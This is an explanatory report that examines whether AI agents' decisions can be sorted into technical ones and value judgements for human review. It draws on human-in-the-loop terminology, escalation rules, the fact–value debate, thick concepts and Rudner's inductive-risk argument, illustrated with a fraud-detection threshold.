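# Can AI decisions be sorted into technical ones and value judgements for human review?

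## The proposal and the terms it uses

An AI agent is a system that acts as well as answers, using tools to run code, call other software or send messages. Organisations that use agents need some way to supervise them. One common plan, which this report calls the routing proposal, divides the work by the kind of decision. The agent settles technical matters by itself, but when it reaches a question of value, such as how much privacy to give up for a convenience, it stops and a person decides.

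Bruce Schneier (2025), who writes on computer security, gives one of the clearest versions of the proposal in IVY's *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*. He separates fact-based decisions from judgment-based ones. Whether a tumour is cancerous is a question of fact, and if a machine reads the test result more accurately than a doctor, a patient should want the machine. Choosing a country's immigration policy requires judgment, as does settling a dispute between one person's right to play music and a neighbour's right to quiet, because no further fact would resolve either. Schneier therefore suggests that people work out the rules, after which "the machines can do the implementing and kick the hard cases back to us". He offers this tentatively, and it conflates hard cases with value conflicts, since a case can be hard only because the facts are unclear.

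The proposal is attractive partly because agents take too many steps for anyone to check each one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, reports that people supervise complex tasks less closely than simple ones, likely because approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. People already review only part of what agents do, so somebody has to choose which part. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes the resulting arrangement, in which agents make most of the routine decisions and people step in for exceptions, high-risk situations and cases that need contextual judgement.

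The proposal also appeals to the belief that people should decide questions of value. According to *Human-controllable AI* (2025), the values in an AI system must come from the collective choices of human societies and not from the logic of the technology. For high-risk operations, such as those involving surgical robots and autonomous weapons, the paper would confine AI to a supporting role and leave the final decision to people. That requirement sorts decisions by risk, which is a different test from whether they involve value judgements. Landing an aircraft in fog is dangerous, yet everyone agrees on the aim. A charity endangers nobody when it chooses the order of causes on its website, but it can't settle by measurement which cause should come first.

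Software development already has a version of the plan. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can take over the inspection of code changes and escalate to people only the changes they flag as uncertain or high-risk. It also addresses the worry that an agent tuned for technical quality may not notice when a change to telemetry (the usage data that a program sends back to its maker) breaks a user's reasonable expectation of privacy. It replies that agents already flag some such patterns, including the logging of personal information, and that their coverage is growing.

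### Decisions and the people who make them

The word "decision" has two senses, which *Decisional value scores* (Waters, Mapp and Honenberger, 2024) illustrates with two sentences. In "You have an important decision to make", the word means a choice point, a situation with two or more ways forward. In "She made a good decision", it means the choice made there. The routing proposal needs both senses, because the sorting has to happen at the choice point, before a person or an AI has made the choice.

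Waters and colleagues also quote the economist Herbert Simon, who used "decision" for any process that narrows many possible actions to the one carried out, whether or not anyone deliberated. This breadth is useful because it lets one say that a coding agent makes a decision when it fills in a default value, without taking a view about machine minds.

A technical decision is one that facts and agreed aims are enough to settle. Choosing the faster of two routines for sorting a given set of records is technical if speed is the agreed aim. A value-laden decision also depends on what is good, right, fair or worth the trade-off. Deciding how much slower a web page may become so that more people can read it is value-laden if nobody has agreed how to weigh speed against accessibility.

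Because these definitions refer to "agreed aims", whether a choice is technical depends partly on what people have already settled. Suppose a company has debated and adopted a policy of deleting customer records after thirty days. An agent that sets the deletion timer to thirty days is making a technical decision. Without the policy, the same line of code would commit the company to a view about how to weigh its customers' privacy against its own convenience. An inspector who looked only at the code could not tell which kind of decision it was. Technical questions, by this definition, can still be difficult and important, such as whether a bridge will carry a given load.

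A system has a human in the loop when its decisions take effect only after a person has made or approved them. Usage varies a good deal. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* uses the phrase for systems in which the AI drives most decisions and people step in selectively, and calls a system "AI-in-the-loop" when a person decides with the machine's advice. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) list several related terms in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*. A human on the loop supervises and intervenes only when necessary, a human in command determines how the system works at a high level, and a system with the human out of the loop runs without direct intervention.

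A person in the loop may have very little influence on the outcome. Chiodo and colleagues model the arrangement on an oracle machine, which in the theory of computation is a program that can pause at certain points and take in an answer from outside, in this case from the person. They call a question to the person "real" only if the possible answers lead to different sets of possible outputs. If the program never asks a real question, the person can only let it run or stop it, which they call trivial monitoring. In endpoint action, the program asks one real question at the end and returns the reply as its output. In involved interaction, it can ask many real questions, with no limit set in advance. Their example is a route planner, which might show the driver one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or work through the whole plan with the driver, starting from where and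 when to travel. An organisation that says it sends value-laden decisions to people could mean any of these three arrangements.

Escalation means stopping to pass a decision to a person instead of acting on it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) specifies a design in which the system suspends the agent, registers the pending decision with a higher authority, and lets the agent continue only when that authority responds. The authority in that design may be another agent with greater authorisation, whereas the routing proposal requires a person.

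An escalation rule is a condition, fixed in advance, under which a system must escalate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical one:

$$\text{escalate} \iff p_{\text{success}} < \tau \;\lor\; \text{action} \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{irreversible}} \;\lor\; \text{cost} > B$$

The agent must stop if its estimated chance of success falls below a threshold τ, if the action is on a list of irreversible ones (deleting files, sending emails), or if the cost exceeds the agent's spending limit B. None of these conditions concerns values, so an agent that is confident, within its spending limit and working on something it can undo never has to stop, however its choice affects people. The routing proposal would add a fourth condition, that the decision is value-laden, which is harder to compute than the cost.

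### One decision or hundreds

*(No) Separation of Concerns* (Cheong, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 33 philosophy papers on AI agents, written for software engineers, gives an example that illustrates the difficulty. A developer asks a coding agent to add a feature to an application. In writing the code, the agent also settles how long the feature keeps user data, whether personal data goes into the logs (the record engineers consult when something breaks), and whether the new screen works with a screen reader, the software that reads a display aloud to blind users. The agent then opens a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague reviews before it joins the shared code. The colleague approves it, so a human was in the loop, but it may be that nobody made any of the three choices on purpose.

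The number of decisions in this example depends on how finely one divides the work. The developer asked for one thing and the colleague approved one thing. Cheong and colleagues pick out three choices inside it, and someone reading line by line would find hundreds, down to the wording of each error message.

Waters and colleagues report that there is no standard way to count the decisions a system makes. In a neural network, the kind of program behind current AI, one can count each output as a decision, or each activation of a node inside the network. They expect different purposes to need different counts, and warn that comparisons between systems mean little unless decisions are counted the same way in both. *Do we have the knowledge we need?* (2026) proposes a model of corporate decision-making in which a trigger leads to a decision and the decision to its execution, but any decision can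 set off further decisions, each with its own execution.

The count matters in practice because it changes what a person can review. In Chiodo and colleagues' route planner example, the machine could ask the driver twenty yes-or-no questions, on matters like speed against fuel economy, and compute a route from the answers. A driver can manage that many questions. The machine could instead present every combination at once and let the driver pick. Formally, this reduces the twenty questions to a single choice, but the list would have $2^{20}$ options, a little over a million, which is too many for anyone to read.

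Anthropic's study has the same problem with measurement. For customers who build their own agents, the company could examine only individual tool calls (single uses of a tool), so tasks with many small steps count more in its sample than tasks with few. For its own coding product, it could also follow whole sessions and measure "turns", the periods from when the agent starts work to when it stops. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and the very longest lasted more than 45 minutes. A statement such as "a person reviews one decision in ten" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies what counts as one decision.

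Philosophers discussed this puzzle long before coding agents existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* recounts Donald Davidson's example of a man who turns on a light by flipping a switch, and so alerts a burglar he does not know about. Davidson held that the man performs one action with three descriptions, and that it is intentional only under the first two. Joel Feinberg used the term "accordion effect" for the way an action's description can be stretched to include more and more of its consequences.

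Alvin Goldman counted several actions where Davidson counted one. The lecture notes *Act individuation and basic acts* (2004) set out his reasons, one of which concerns values. Suppose I repay my debt to Smith in silver dollars because I know he likes them. Paying in silver dollars goes beyond my duty, but repaying the debt does not. Goldman reasoned that they cannot be the same act if one has a moral property that the other lacks. Davidson's side can reply that this counts absurdly many actions, since a man who flips one switch has surely not done a dozen things.

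Suppose the coding agent writes a line that records each failed payment, including the customer's home address. For Davidson, this is one action that looks technical when described as "logs failed payments" and value-laden when described as "stores home addresses". A supervisor would then be sorting descriptions, and somebody has to choose which description to use. For Goldman, there are two acts, but the agent performs both with the same line of code, so it cannot keep one and hand the other to the supervisor. On either view, it matters how detailed the description is.

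The person instructing a coding agent has some influence over its design decisions, often without knowing it. *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* (2026) reports that Konrad and colleagues showed that the wording of a request alone leads coding agents to build structurally different systems for the same task. Konrad and colleagues describe agents making architectural decisions that nobody reviews as such. Cheong and colleagues advise teams to name the types of choice an agent must not make alone, and to have each pull request list every choice that the task left open. The advice is sensible, though they say nobody has yet tested it with software teams, and listing every choice requires someone to have already decided what counts as a choice.

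That prior decision is a second-order decision, a term *Decisions about Decisions* (2023) uses for the choice of a strategy that lightens later decisions, such as adopting a rule or delegating to someone else. Some strategies require a lot of thought in advance and little afterwards, while others shift the burden onto whoever receives the delegated question. A sorting rule for AI decisions is one such strategy. Somebody has to write it, and second-order decisions raise their own political and ethical issues.

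### Four claims

The routing proposal sounds like one idea, but it rests on four claims.

1. Division: decisions divide into technical and value-laden ones.
2. Recognition: someone or something can recognise the value-laden decisions before they are made.
3. Remainder: once the value-laden decisions have gone to people, what remains is free of value judgements.
4. Authority: people decide the value-laden ones better than the machine would, or with more authority.

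Division and recognition can fail separately. If the coding agent's choice of retention period is value-laden, as any privacy lawyer would say once someone pointed it out, then division holds for that case. Recognition may still fail, because the agent picks a common default and the reviewer sees only a number in the code. Cheong and colleagues connect this to ethical fading, a term from research on human decision-making for when people overlook the moral side of what they are doing.

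If recognition does work, the agent stops to ask about retention, logging and the screen reader, and a person answers all three questions. The agent then chooses which faults to fix first and how much testing is enough before release. The second choice depends partly on whom an undetected fault would affect and how badly. If choices like these contain value judgements, the remainder claim is false even though a person answered every question the agent recognised. This failure would be easy to miss, because the records would show that the agent had asked whenever it was supposed to.

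The authority claim is that people should decide both because they decide better and because the decision is theirs to make. Keith Douglas, a reader of Schneier's blog, asked in a comment on the essay whether we should reject out of hand a claim that a system is better than people at some ethical or political matter, or stop reserving that matter for humans. A good enough machine would remove the first reason for people to decide but not the second, since a town's budget belongs to its voters however badly they vote. The developer who receives the question about screen readers might not have either advantage, because they may know less about blind users than the agent does and have no mandate to speak for them.

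The recognition claim depends on the division claim, because nobody can recognise members of a kind that does not exist, although a rough division with many borderline cases might be enough for a useful rule. The authority claim depends on neither, since someone who thinks that facts and values can never be separated can still hold that people should have the last word. That person would need some other way to choose which decisions to send for human review.

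## Facts, values and words that carry both

If decisions divide into technical ones and value judgements, people should be able to describe the facts of a case without also judging them. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about how far this is possible. Two ideas from that argument bear on whether decisions can be divided this way: the gap between "is" and "ought", and the distinction between facts and values. These are different ideas, though people often treat them as one.

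### The gap between "is" and "ought"

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the Scottish philosopher David Hume asks readers to examine a wilful murder and look for the fact that makes it a vice. They will find passions, motives, volitions and thoughts, but no such fact. "The vice entirely escapes you, as long as you consider the object", he writes, and you find it only when you look inside yourself and notice a feeling of disapproval. He then complains that writers on morals move without warning from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be. Hume argues that an "ought" expresses a new relation, so a writer who derives it from an "is" must explain how.

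*Hume on practical reasoning* notes that the interpretation of this passage is controversial. Later philosophers drew from it the thesis, which they call Hume's Law, that no valid argument leads from purely non-evaluative premises to an evaluative conclusion, except in trivial cases. Suppose the coding agent's log of failed payments holds 40,000 home addresses and nobody has opened it for a year. These facts alone don't imply that the company should delete the log or that it should keep it. If we add the premise that a company should not keep personal data it doesn't use, it follows that the company should delete the log. An agreed aim can turn a value-laden decision into a technical one by supplying such a premise.

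Hume's Law is consistent with facts mattering a great deal to values. For example, the number of addresses in the log matters to anyone who cares about privacy. The law is also consistent with some value judgements being true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* points out that the gap could exist even if values were a special kind of fact. Because the law concerns which conclusions follow from which premises, it does not guarantee that every sentence, let alone every decision, belongs on one side or the other.

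### The fact–value distinction

That guarantee would have to come from the fact–value distinction, which is a looser idea. In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays* (2004), the American philosopher Hilary Putnam begins his attack on the distinction with a familiar question: "Is that supposed to be a fact or a value judgment?" Whoever asks this assumes that a value judgement can't also be a statement of fact, and usually that it must be subjective.

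Lars Bergström (2002), in *Putnam on the Fact-Value Dichotomy*, defends the distinction against Putnam's earlier writings and lists five theses that Putnam might have in mind:

1. No statement is both factual and evaluative.
2. Factual and evaluative statements have no logical connection.
3. The truth of a factual statement does not depend on any value judgement.
4. People can establish facts beyond controversy, but not values.
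5. Evaluative statements are neither true nor false.

Bergström thinks the distinction needs only the first two, suitably interpreted. The routing proposal needs something like the first. It doesn't need the fifth, since a town could let voters decide its budget while believing that some budgets really are better than others.

The first thesis seems to have easy counterexamples. "Bill Clinton is a good president" implies that Clinton is a president and also evaluates him. Bergström responds by defining any such mixed statement as evaluative. He believes that most people already use the word this way. This works well enough as a defence of the distinction, but it would be a burdensome rule for supervising AI. An agent that handles late payments would have to stop whenever it judged that a customer had a good excuse. If mixed statements are common, the routing proposal would keep its two categories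 but send most of the work to people.

### Thick concepts

Mixed statements are common partly because many single words both describe and evaluate. Philosophers call the concepts behind such words thick. Calling an act selfish, for example, normally criticises it and also says that the person put their own interests ahead of other people's. "Good", "bad", "right" and "wrong" are called thin concepts because they evaluate an action while describing very little of it. Bernard Williams, who introduced the term "thick concept" in 1985, held that facts about the world guide how we use such a concept, and that when it applies, it often gives someone a reason to act.

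Instructions to AI systems are full of words that both describe and evaluate. A website asks a model to remove "abusive" posts, a bank tells its chat assistant to pass "vulnerable customers" to trained staff, and an insurer wants its software to flag drivers who were "negligent". Facts limit where all three words apply. A driver who was stationary at a red light when another car hit him from behind was not negligent, whatever anyone feels about him. But someone who calls a driver negligent is also judging that he took less care than he should have. The evaluation in "vulnerable" is less obvious. A customer who has just lost her husband and a customer with a new baby may both be short of sleep and money, and a bank that calls only the first one vulnerable has made a judgement about whom it owes extra care.

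Philippa Foot argued in 1958 that some words of this kind cross Hume's gap. She thought that anyone who accepts that an act causes offence by indicating lack of respect cannot consistently deny that it is rude, yet "rude" expresses condemnation just as "bad" does. If she was right, a machine could reach at least some evaluative conclusions by checking facts.

The usual reply applies the same form of argument to "lewd", a word whose values many people reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version modelled on one by the philosopher R. M. Hare. Someone can agree that a dance is an overt sexual display and refuse to condemn it. If "overt sexual display" entailed "lewd", and "lewd" entailed "bad in a certain way", she would be contradicting herself, which she plainly isn't. This reply doesn't quite refute Foot's argument. A dried plum is still a prune even if someone who admits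 it is a dried plum refuses to call it a prune, and perhaps "lewd" is true of the dance whether or not she will use the word.

### Whether description and evaluation come apart

John McDowell gave the best-known argument that the descriptive and evaluative sides of a thick concept are inseparable. If "lewd" were a neutral description with disapproval attached, an outsider who didn't grasp the disapproval could still learn the description and pick out exactly the acts that insiders call lewd, including acts nobody had discussed before. McDowell thought such an outsider could not do this, because insiders extend the word to new cases by seeing what is objectionable about them. Koons (2001) summarises the point in terms of feeling, saying that a person who lacked our characteristic concerns could not tell where our moral concepts apply.

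Putnam supports this with the word "cruel". Hare seems to have thought its descriptive part was something like "causing to suffer deeply". But before anaesthesia, surgeons caused terrible pain and were not normally cruel. And a person who debauches a gifted youth to stop them fulfilling their talent may be extremely cruel, even if the victim never feels obvious pain. Changing the description to "causing needless pain" might exclude the surgeons, but deciding whether pain was needless requires a judgement about whether its purpose was worth it.

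Putnam holds that people can acquire the concept only if they share the ethical outlook behind it at some point. To use it well, they must still be able to imagine holding that outlook, though he does not claim that the evaluation must move them every time.

Separabilists, such as Hare and Simon Blackburn, think the descriptive and evaluative parts of these words can be separated. Many, though not all, are non-cognitivists, who hold that value judgements mainly express attitudes rather than beliefs. In *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein’s Rule-Following Considerations*, Croom describes non-cognitivists as holding that a person can master the descriptive part independently of the evaluation.

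In one of Hare's classroom examples, a boy spits in a classmate's face, the classmate hits him, and the teacher calls the hitting rude. The classmate grins at his opponent and agrees that it was rude. Hare concluded that a person can agree that an act was rude without condemning it. Putnam replies that the classmate may well think both that rudeness is bad and that his opponent deserved it. This is why it is worth saying that it is sometimes right to be rude, while nobody bothers to say that it is sometimes right to go to a restaurant.

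Blackburn separates a word's description from its evaluation because criticism seems to require it. He objects to men who call adult women "cute", because they admire an infantile and unthreatening manner. To make this objection, he says, a critic must be able to identify the manner without endorsing the admiration. Opponents can answer that "cute" may imply a rough neutral description, which is enough for the critic, even if no neutral description covers exactly the same cases as the word.

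Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka offer a more careful version of separabilism, which I find more plausible than Hare's but less helpful to the routing proposal.

On their analysis, "distributively just" means roughly that a distribution is good and has some unspecified distributional properties that make any distribution with them good. The description and the evaluation are distinct here, but an outsider still can't tell which distributions are just, because they don't know which properties make a distribution good. A similar analysis of "abusive" would be "a message that is bad because of something in how it treats a person", without specifying what that something is.

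Even if "abusive" has separable descriptive and evaluative parts, the routing proposal needs a neutral description that fits all abusive posts and no others, so that a machine can apply the word as a technical matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the general claim that such descriptions are available Descriptive Equivalence, and notes that separabilists can reject it. Separabilists could therefore be right about what the word means even if engineers have no such description to program.

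Pekka Väyrynen, who also wrote the encyclopedia's entry, argues instead that speakers convey the evaluation when they use a thick word, and that it is not part of what makes the sentence true. For example, someone who rejects the sexual morality behind the word "chaste" will avoid saying "Isolde is chaste". She will also avoid "Isolde isn't chaste" and "Is Isolde chaste?", though neither states that Isolde is chaste. The word seems to convey praise even in these sentences, which would be unusual if the praise were part of its literal meaning.

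Other evidence suggests that badness is part of the meaning of "cruel". It sounds contradictory to say that mocking an insecure person for fun is cruel but not bad in any way. Brent Kyle also explains some of the "chaste" examples differently. He argues that asking whether Isolde is chaste means treating it as a real possibility, which a person who thinks that nothing deserves the word won't do.

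If Väyrynen is right, "this post is abusive" might be true or false without any verdict on the post as a whole. Somebody would still have to decide whether abuse is bad enough to justify removing a post, but that value judgement would be part of the instruction to remove abusive posts rather than the meaning of "abusive".

### Contested words and vague words

Competent speakers also disagree about what some evaluative words require. In 1956 W. B. Gallie called the concepts behind such words essentially contested, and his examples included art, democracy and social justice. Such a concept names something valued that has several elements, which people weigh differently. Each side knows that others use the word differently and can give respectable reasons for its own use. Neither evidence nor a dictionary will settle the dispute, though all sides trace the concept back to some shared example.

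A vague word is different from one whose meaning is disputed. "Tall" is vague because no exact height separates tall people from the rest, but everyone agrees that height is what counts. A theme park that needs a cut-off for a ride can pick 140 centimetres without taking a side on what tallness is. People disagree about what counts when they call something "fair", so a lender that defines fair treatment as equal approval rates for two groups has sided against those who think fairness means applying the same credit standard to everyone.

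Ronald Dworkin distinguishes between a concept and a conception. A father who tells his children not to treat others unfairly appeals to the concept of fairness. He expects them to apply it to situations he never thought of, and is ready to learn that some of his own examples were wrong. If he told them to follow a particular theory of fairness, he would be giving them a conception. An organisation that tells an AI system to "be fair" leaves the choice of conception to the system. If the organisation specifies a formula, it makes that choice itself, and the remaining decisions may well be technical.

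The term "vulnerable customer" can be both vague and contested. A bank may be unsure how low a customer's income has to be to qualify, and it can fix that by setting a threshold. Its staff may also disagree about whether a gambler who lost his savings belongs in the category at all, which a threshold would not resolve.

### A classifier for abusive posts

Suppose a forum runs a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, under the instruction "remove abusive posts within an hour". Most of this is easy to restate in neutral terms. "Remove" can become "hide from everyone except the author and the moderators", and "within an hour" is neutral already. An engineer could also restate a good part of "abusive" by having the program remove any post that meets one of these conditions:

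- it contains a word from a fixed list of slurs;
- it announces that the writer will injure a named person;
- it gives a private person's home address;
- it is the writer's eleventh message to someone who has blocked them.

A clerk who saw nothing wrong with abuse could apply all four, but as McDowell's outsider he would make mistakes that a member of the forum would not. He would remove a post in which a woman warns others about a stranger by quoting the slurs he sent her. He would leave up "Good morning! 212 days", a message to a bereaved father from a user who torments him by counting the days since his son died. The engineer could add a rule against counting days, but it would also remove messages from the father's sister, who is counting them with him in sympathy.

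So the neutral version can't guide decisions about new cases, and it can't be used to measure its own errors. To find out how many abusive posts the list misses, someone has to read a sample of posts and decide which are abusive, using the word that the list was supposed to replace.

The list still has advantages. Members can read it and argue about it before it affects anyone, and they can predict what it will remove. Once they have adopted it as their policy, applying it is a technical decision, like setting the deletion timer to an agreed thirty days. Choosing the list and revising it are value-laden decisions.

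The forum could instead train its classifier on posts that people have labelled. If the classifier then sorted new posts correctly, including ones like the message to the father, there would be two possible explanations. It may have found a neutral pattern that fits the abusive posts and that no person could state, in which case it has mastered the word from outside and McDowell was wrong about this word. Or it may have learned to track the labellers' evaluations, in which case it has not mastered the word from outside. A good score on familiar kinds of post fits either explanation. In both cases the forum has relied on the value judgements of the labellers, and of whoever decided how sure the classifier must be before it removes a post.

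### What a blurred boundary shows

Thousands of words, like "abusive", both describe and evaluate, but this doesn't show that the division claim is false. There could still be separate categories to sort decisions into. Even Putnam, who did more than most to attack the dichotomy between facts and values, does not conclude that there are none.

Putnam contrasts a dichotomy, which is supposed to apply to every meaningful judgement, with an ordinary distinction, which applies only within a limited range. He thinks it would be premature to deny that a class exists merely because its boundaries are vague. He says we can tell ethical judgements from others, much as we can tell chemical judgements from those outside chemistry, and that this is useful in some contexts. Bergström, arguing for the other side, also admits that it is often hard in practice to tell whether someone is making a factual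 or an evaluative statement, but still finds the distinction useful. They disagree largely about what philosophical conclusions the distinction can support, and a rule for supervising software needs a much weaker distinction than the one they dispute.

Clear cases are easy to find. Whether a file has more than 40,000 rows is a factual question, but counting could not settle whether a forum should allow its members to mock each other's religions. Thick concepts, which describe and evaluate at once, don't make these cases less clear, because many words, such as "square" and "recursive", only describe.

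Eliminating the clear cases would require an argument that every statement is evaluative. Bergström constructs one from views that Putnam held in the 1980s. Putnam then thought that a true statement is one that would be justified under ideal conditions, and that to call a statement justified is to say that people ought to accept it. On these views, since "snow is white" is equivalent to "it is true that snow is white", it is also equivalent to a claim about what people ought to accept. Bergström doubts that Putnam would have endorsed this result. He would himself reject the equivalence between "snow is white" and "it is true that snow is white" under any theory that makes truth evaluative. Putnam had also abandoned that theory of truth by 1994. Even if the argument were sound, it would not help in choosing what to send for human review, since it would apply equally to statements about the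 number of rows in a file and about the rules on mocking religion.

The division claim therefore holds in a modest form. Some decisions are clearly technical, some are clearly value-laden, and many are mixed. The proportions will vary with the work, and a content moderator can expect far more mixed cases than a database engineer. Putnam also warns that picking out a class of ethical judgements by their familiar vocabulary does not show that the remaining judgements are all of one kind. An agent that escalated every decision containing a word like "abusive" or "fair" could still miss decisions that depend on values but lack those words.

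## Value judgements inside technical work

Suppose an insurer's software estimates a 0.5 probability that a claim for a stolen bicycle is fraudulent. The estimate contains no word like "abusive" or "fair", but it doesn't by itself settle whether the software should pay the claim or stop it. An argument from 1953 suggests that choices like this one aren't purely technical, contrary to the remainder claim that only technical choices are left once people have settled the questions of value.

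### How much evidence is enough

Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, was dissatisfied with the usual reasons for thinking that science involves values. People pointed out that scientists choose which problems to study, and that they have biases like everyone else. A defender of value-free science can answer that the choice of problem comes before the science starts, and that bias is a fault which good method reduces. Someone defending the routing proposal could answer in much the same way, since a person chooses the agent's task and the agent only carries it out. Rudner therefore looked for a value judgement inside the method itself. His argument runs as follows:

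1. Scientists, as part of their job, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. No evidence ever makes a scientific hypothesis certain.
3. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis has to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.
5. So scientists make value judgements as part of their job.

We want a laboratory to be very confident before it declares a drug free of a lethal dose of some toxic ingredient, because a mistake could kill people. We would accept weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Statisticians openly choose how much evidence to require when they pick a significance level. When there is no effect, a test at the 5 per cent level will still show one about one time in twenty. Rudner quotes a textbook's remark that "there is nothing sacred" about the customary levels.

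The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". Heather Douglas explains in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that Hempel also thought a value judgement can never support a hypothesis or count against it. For example, hoping that a drug is safe is not evidence that it is. Values affect only how much evidence to require, so one can accept the 1953 argument without approving of wishful thinking.

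Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's physicists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether any of them had asked themselves that question in those terms. He did not claim that scientists notice when they make such judgements. With software, the question is even easier to miss because the standard of evidence may be a default setting in a code library.

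### The threshold in a fraud case

For a classifier that answers yes or no, we can state exactly how the right answer depends on the costs of error. Let $p$ be the probability that an insurance claim is fraudulent. Stopping an honest claim is a false alarm, with cost $C_{FA}$, and paying a fraudulent one is a miss, with cost $C_M$. These costs include any harm the insurer cares about, including harm to its customers. Correct decisions cost nothing.

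Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, gives the standard rule for choosing between two acts. For each way the world might be, take the difference in value between the acts, multiply it by the probability that the world is that way, and add up the results. If the claim is fraudulent, stopping it is better than paying it by $C_M$. If it is honest, stopping it is worse by $C_{FA}$. So the insurer should stop the claim when

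$$p\,C_M - (1-p)\,C_{FA} > 0,$$

which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{C_{FA}}{C_{FA} + C_M}.$$

Suppose one insurer worries most about fraud and considers a miss four times as bad as a false alarm. Its threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. Another worries most about mistreating honest customers and considers a false alarm four times as bad as a miss, so its threshold is 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. The first insurer stops the bicycle claim and the second pays it, although both use the same software, accept the same probability and do the arithmetic correctly. If each receives a hundred claims that score 0.5, the first will hold up about fifty honest people and the second will pay about fifty fraudsters.

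Leaving the threshold at 0.5 doesn't avoid the problem, since that treats the two mistakes as equally bad. More data wouldn't help much either. An insurer can measure how much money it loses to fraud and how many days its honest customers wait, but it can't measure how many days of waiting are as bad as losing a thousand dollars. The answer may also differ from claim to claim. A family with a burst pipe suffers more from a week's delay than a man who has lost a spare bicycle.

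If the insurer has debated all this and adopted a ratio of four to one, applying the threshold is a technical decision, like setting the deletion timer. So the routing proposal seems easy to fix if people decide in advance how bad each kind of error is and the machine does the arithmetic.

### Choices made before the threshold

Douglas gives reasons to think the repair won't be enough. Hempel had considered inductive risk only at the point where scientists accept or reject a hypothesis. Douglas argues that they also run this risk earlier, when they choose a method, describe their data and pick the background assumptions for interpreting it. A mistake at any of these points may harm other people.

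Her examples come from studies of whether dioxin, a pollutant, causes cancer in laboratory animals. A strict standard of statistical significance produces fewer false positives but more false negatives, and a lax standard does the reverse. Reducing both requires a better test, such as one with more animals. Describing the data also involves judgement. Groups of pathologists who looked at the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which ones showed cancer. A pathologist who is unsure about a slide still has to record something, and calling every doubtful slide a tumour makes dioxin look more dangerous than calling them all healthy.

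Somebody also had to decide which of the insurer's old claims to label as fraudulent before the fraud software could score anything. Investigators had perhaps proved fraud in a few hundred cases and suspected it in several thousand. If the engineers count suspected cases as fraud, the software will flag more honest customers, and if they count only proven cases, it will miss more fraudsters. They may also have thrown out incomplete forms, many of which came from people who struggle with written English. The four-to-one ratio that the board approved covers neither choice. *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders* (2021), a paper on explaining AI decisions, describes both kinds of value judgement in training data, namely whom to include and how much each type of error matters, which it treats as more an ethical, political and social matter than one of accuracy.

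Douglas also distinguishes two roles for values. Values play a direct role when researchers refuse to experiment on people without their consent, because the researchers object to what the experiment would do to those people, however accurate its results. With inductive risk the role is indirect, because the concern is the harm a mistake would cause. An organisation can give its AI system a list of rules covering many of the direct concerns, such as a ban on using medical records to score claims. The indirect concerns come up wherever the system might be wrong. For example, a coding agent that stops testing a new feature has in effect accepted the hypothesis that the feature works.

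### Reporting a probability and leaving the rest to others

Jeffrey agreed that accepting a hypothesis takes a value judgement, and concluded that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses at all. Suppose tests make it highly probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. The probability could be high enough for a vet to inoculate a monkey but too low for a doctor to inoculate a child. Whether the scientist declares the batch safe or unsafe, the verdict will be wrong for one of them. The scientist should instead tell both the probability and let each decide based on what is at stake.

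Jeffrey's account fits software better than it fits scientists. He conceded that it looks nothing like ordinary science, where textbooks list Maxwell's equations without attaching a degree of confirmation. But a classifier typically produces a score already. The insurer can send the same score of 0.5 to the department that pays claims and to the one that decides whether to call the police, and each can apply its own threshold. People would then make the value judgements, as the routing proposal intends.

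Rudner anticipated this move. He wrote that a scientist who determines that the probability is $p$ has thereby accepted the hypothesis that it is $p$, and that accepting a hypothesis takes a value judgement. Jeffrey replied that accepting hypotheses about probabilities is no more a scientist's job than accepting any others, though he counted Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for his own view. Jeffrey seems to be right in principle, since someone can be 70 per cent confident that it will rain without having accepted any hypothesis about their own confidence. Dressel reaches a similar conclusion in *Inductive risk*. He imagines an ideal scientist who reasons with probabilities throughout, and argues that inductive risk doesn't show that this scientist must make non-epistemic value judgements, meaning those that concern something other than the pursuit of knowledge.

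The people who build real systems are far from ideal. Before an insurer relies on the scores, someone has to check that about half of the claims scored 0.5 are fraudulent, and decide that the match is close enough. That person accepts a hypothesis about the software, with the usual consequences if it is wrong. So the rejoinder applies to the people who test and release a model, even if it fails for the model's individual scores.

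*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) makes the same point about benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. One of its cases is the Fragile Families Challenge, in which research teams tried to predict how children's lives would turn out and did poorly. Wrongly concluding from the low scores that life outcomes are hard to predict could lead governments to settle for less effective policies, while wrongly concluding that they are easy to predict could lead governments to waste money on algorithmic policies that harm the people they were meant to help. The paper argues that weighing these risks takes a value judgement, and on balance it treats the scores as an important caveat for anyone developing algorithmic policies.

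Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, defends a version of the 1953 conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly because of the form in which they have to report their results. Similarly, when a fraud score reaches a claims handler as a green, amber or red light, whoever decided that amber starts at 0.3 has already made part of the handler's decision. Douglas objects more generally that people treat what scientists say as authoritative, and that the officials who use a finding never learn of the risks scientists took in arriving at it. Those officials can't weigh choices they don't know about, such as how the pathologists recorded doubtful slides.

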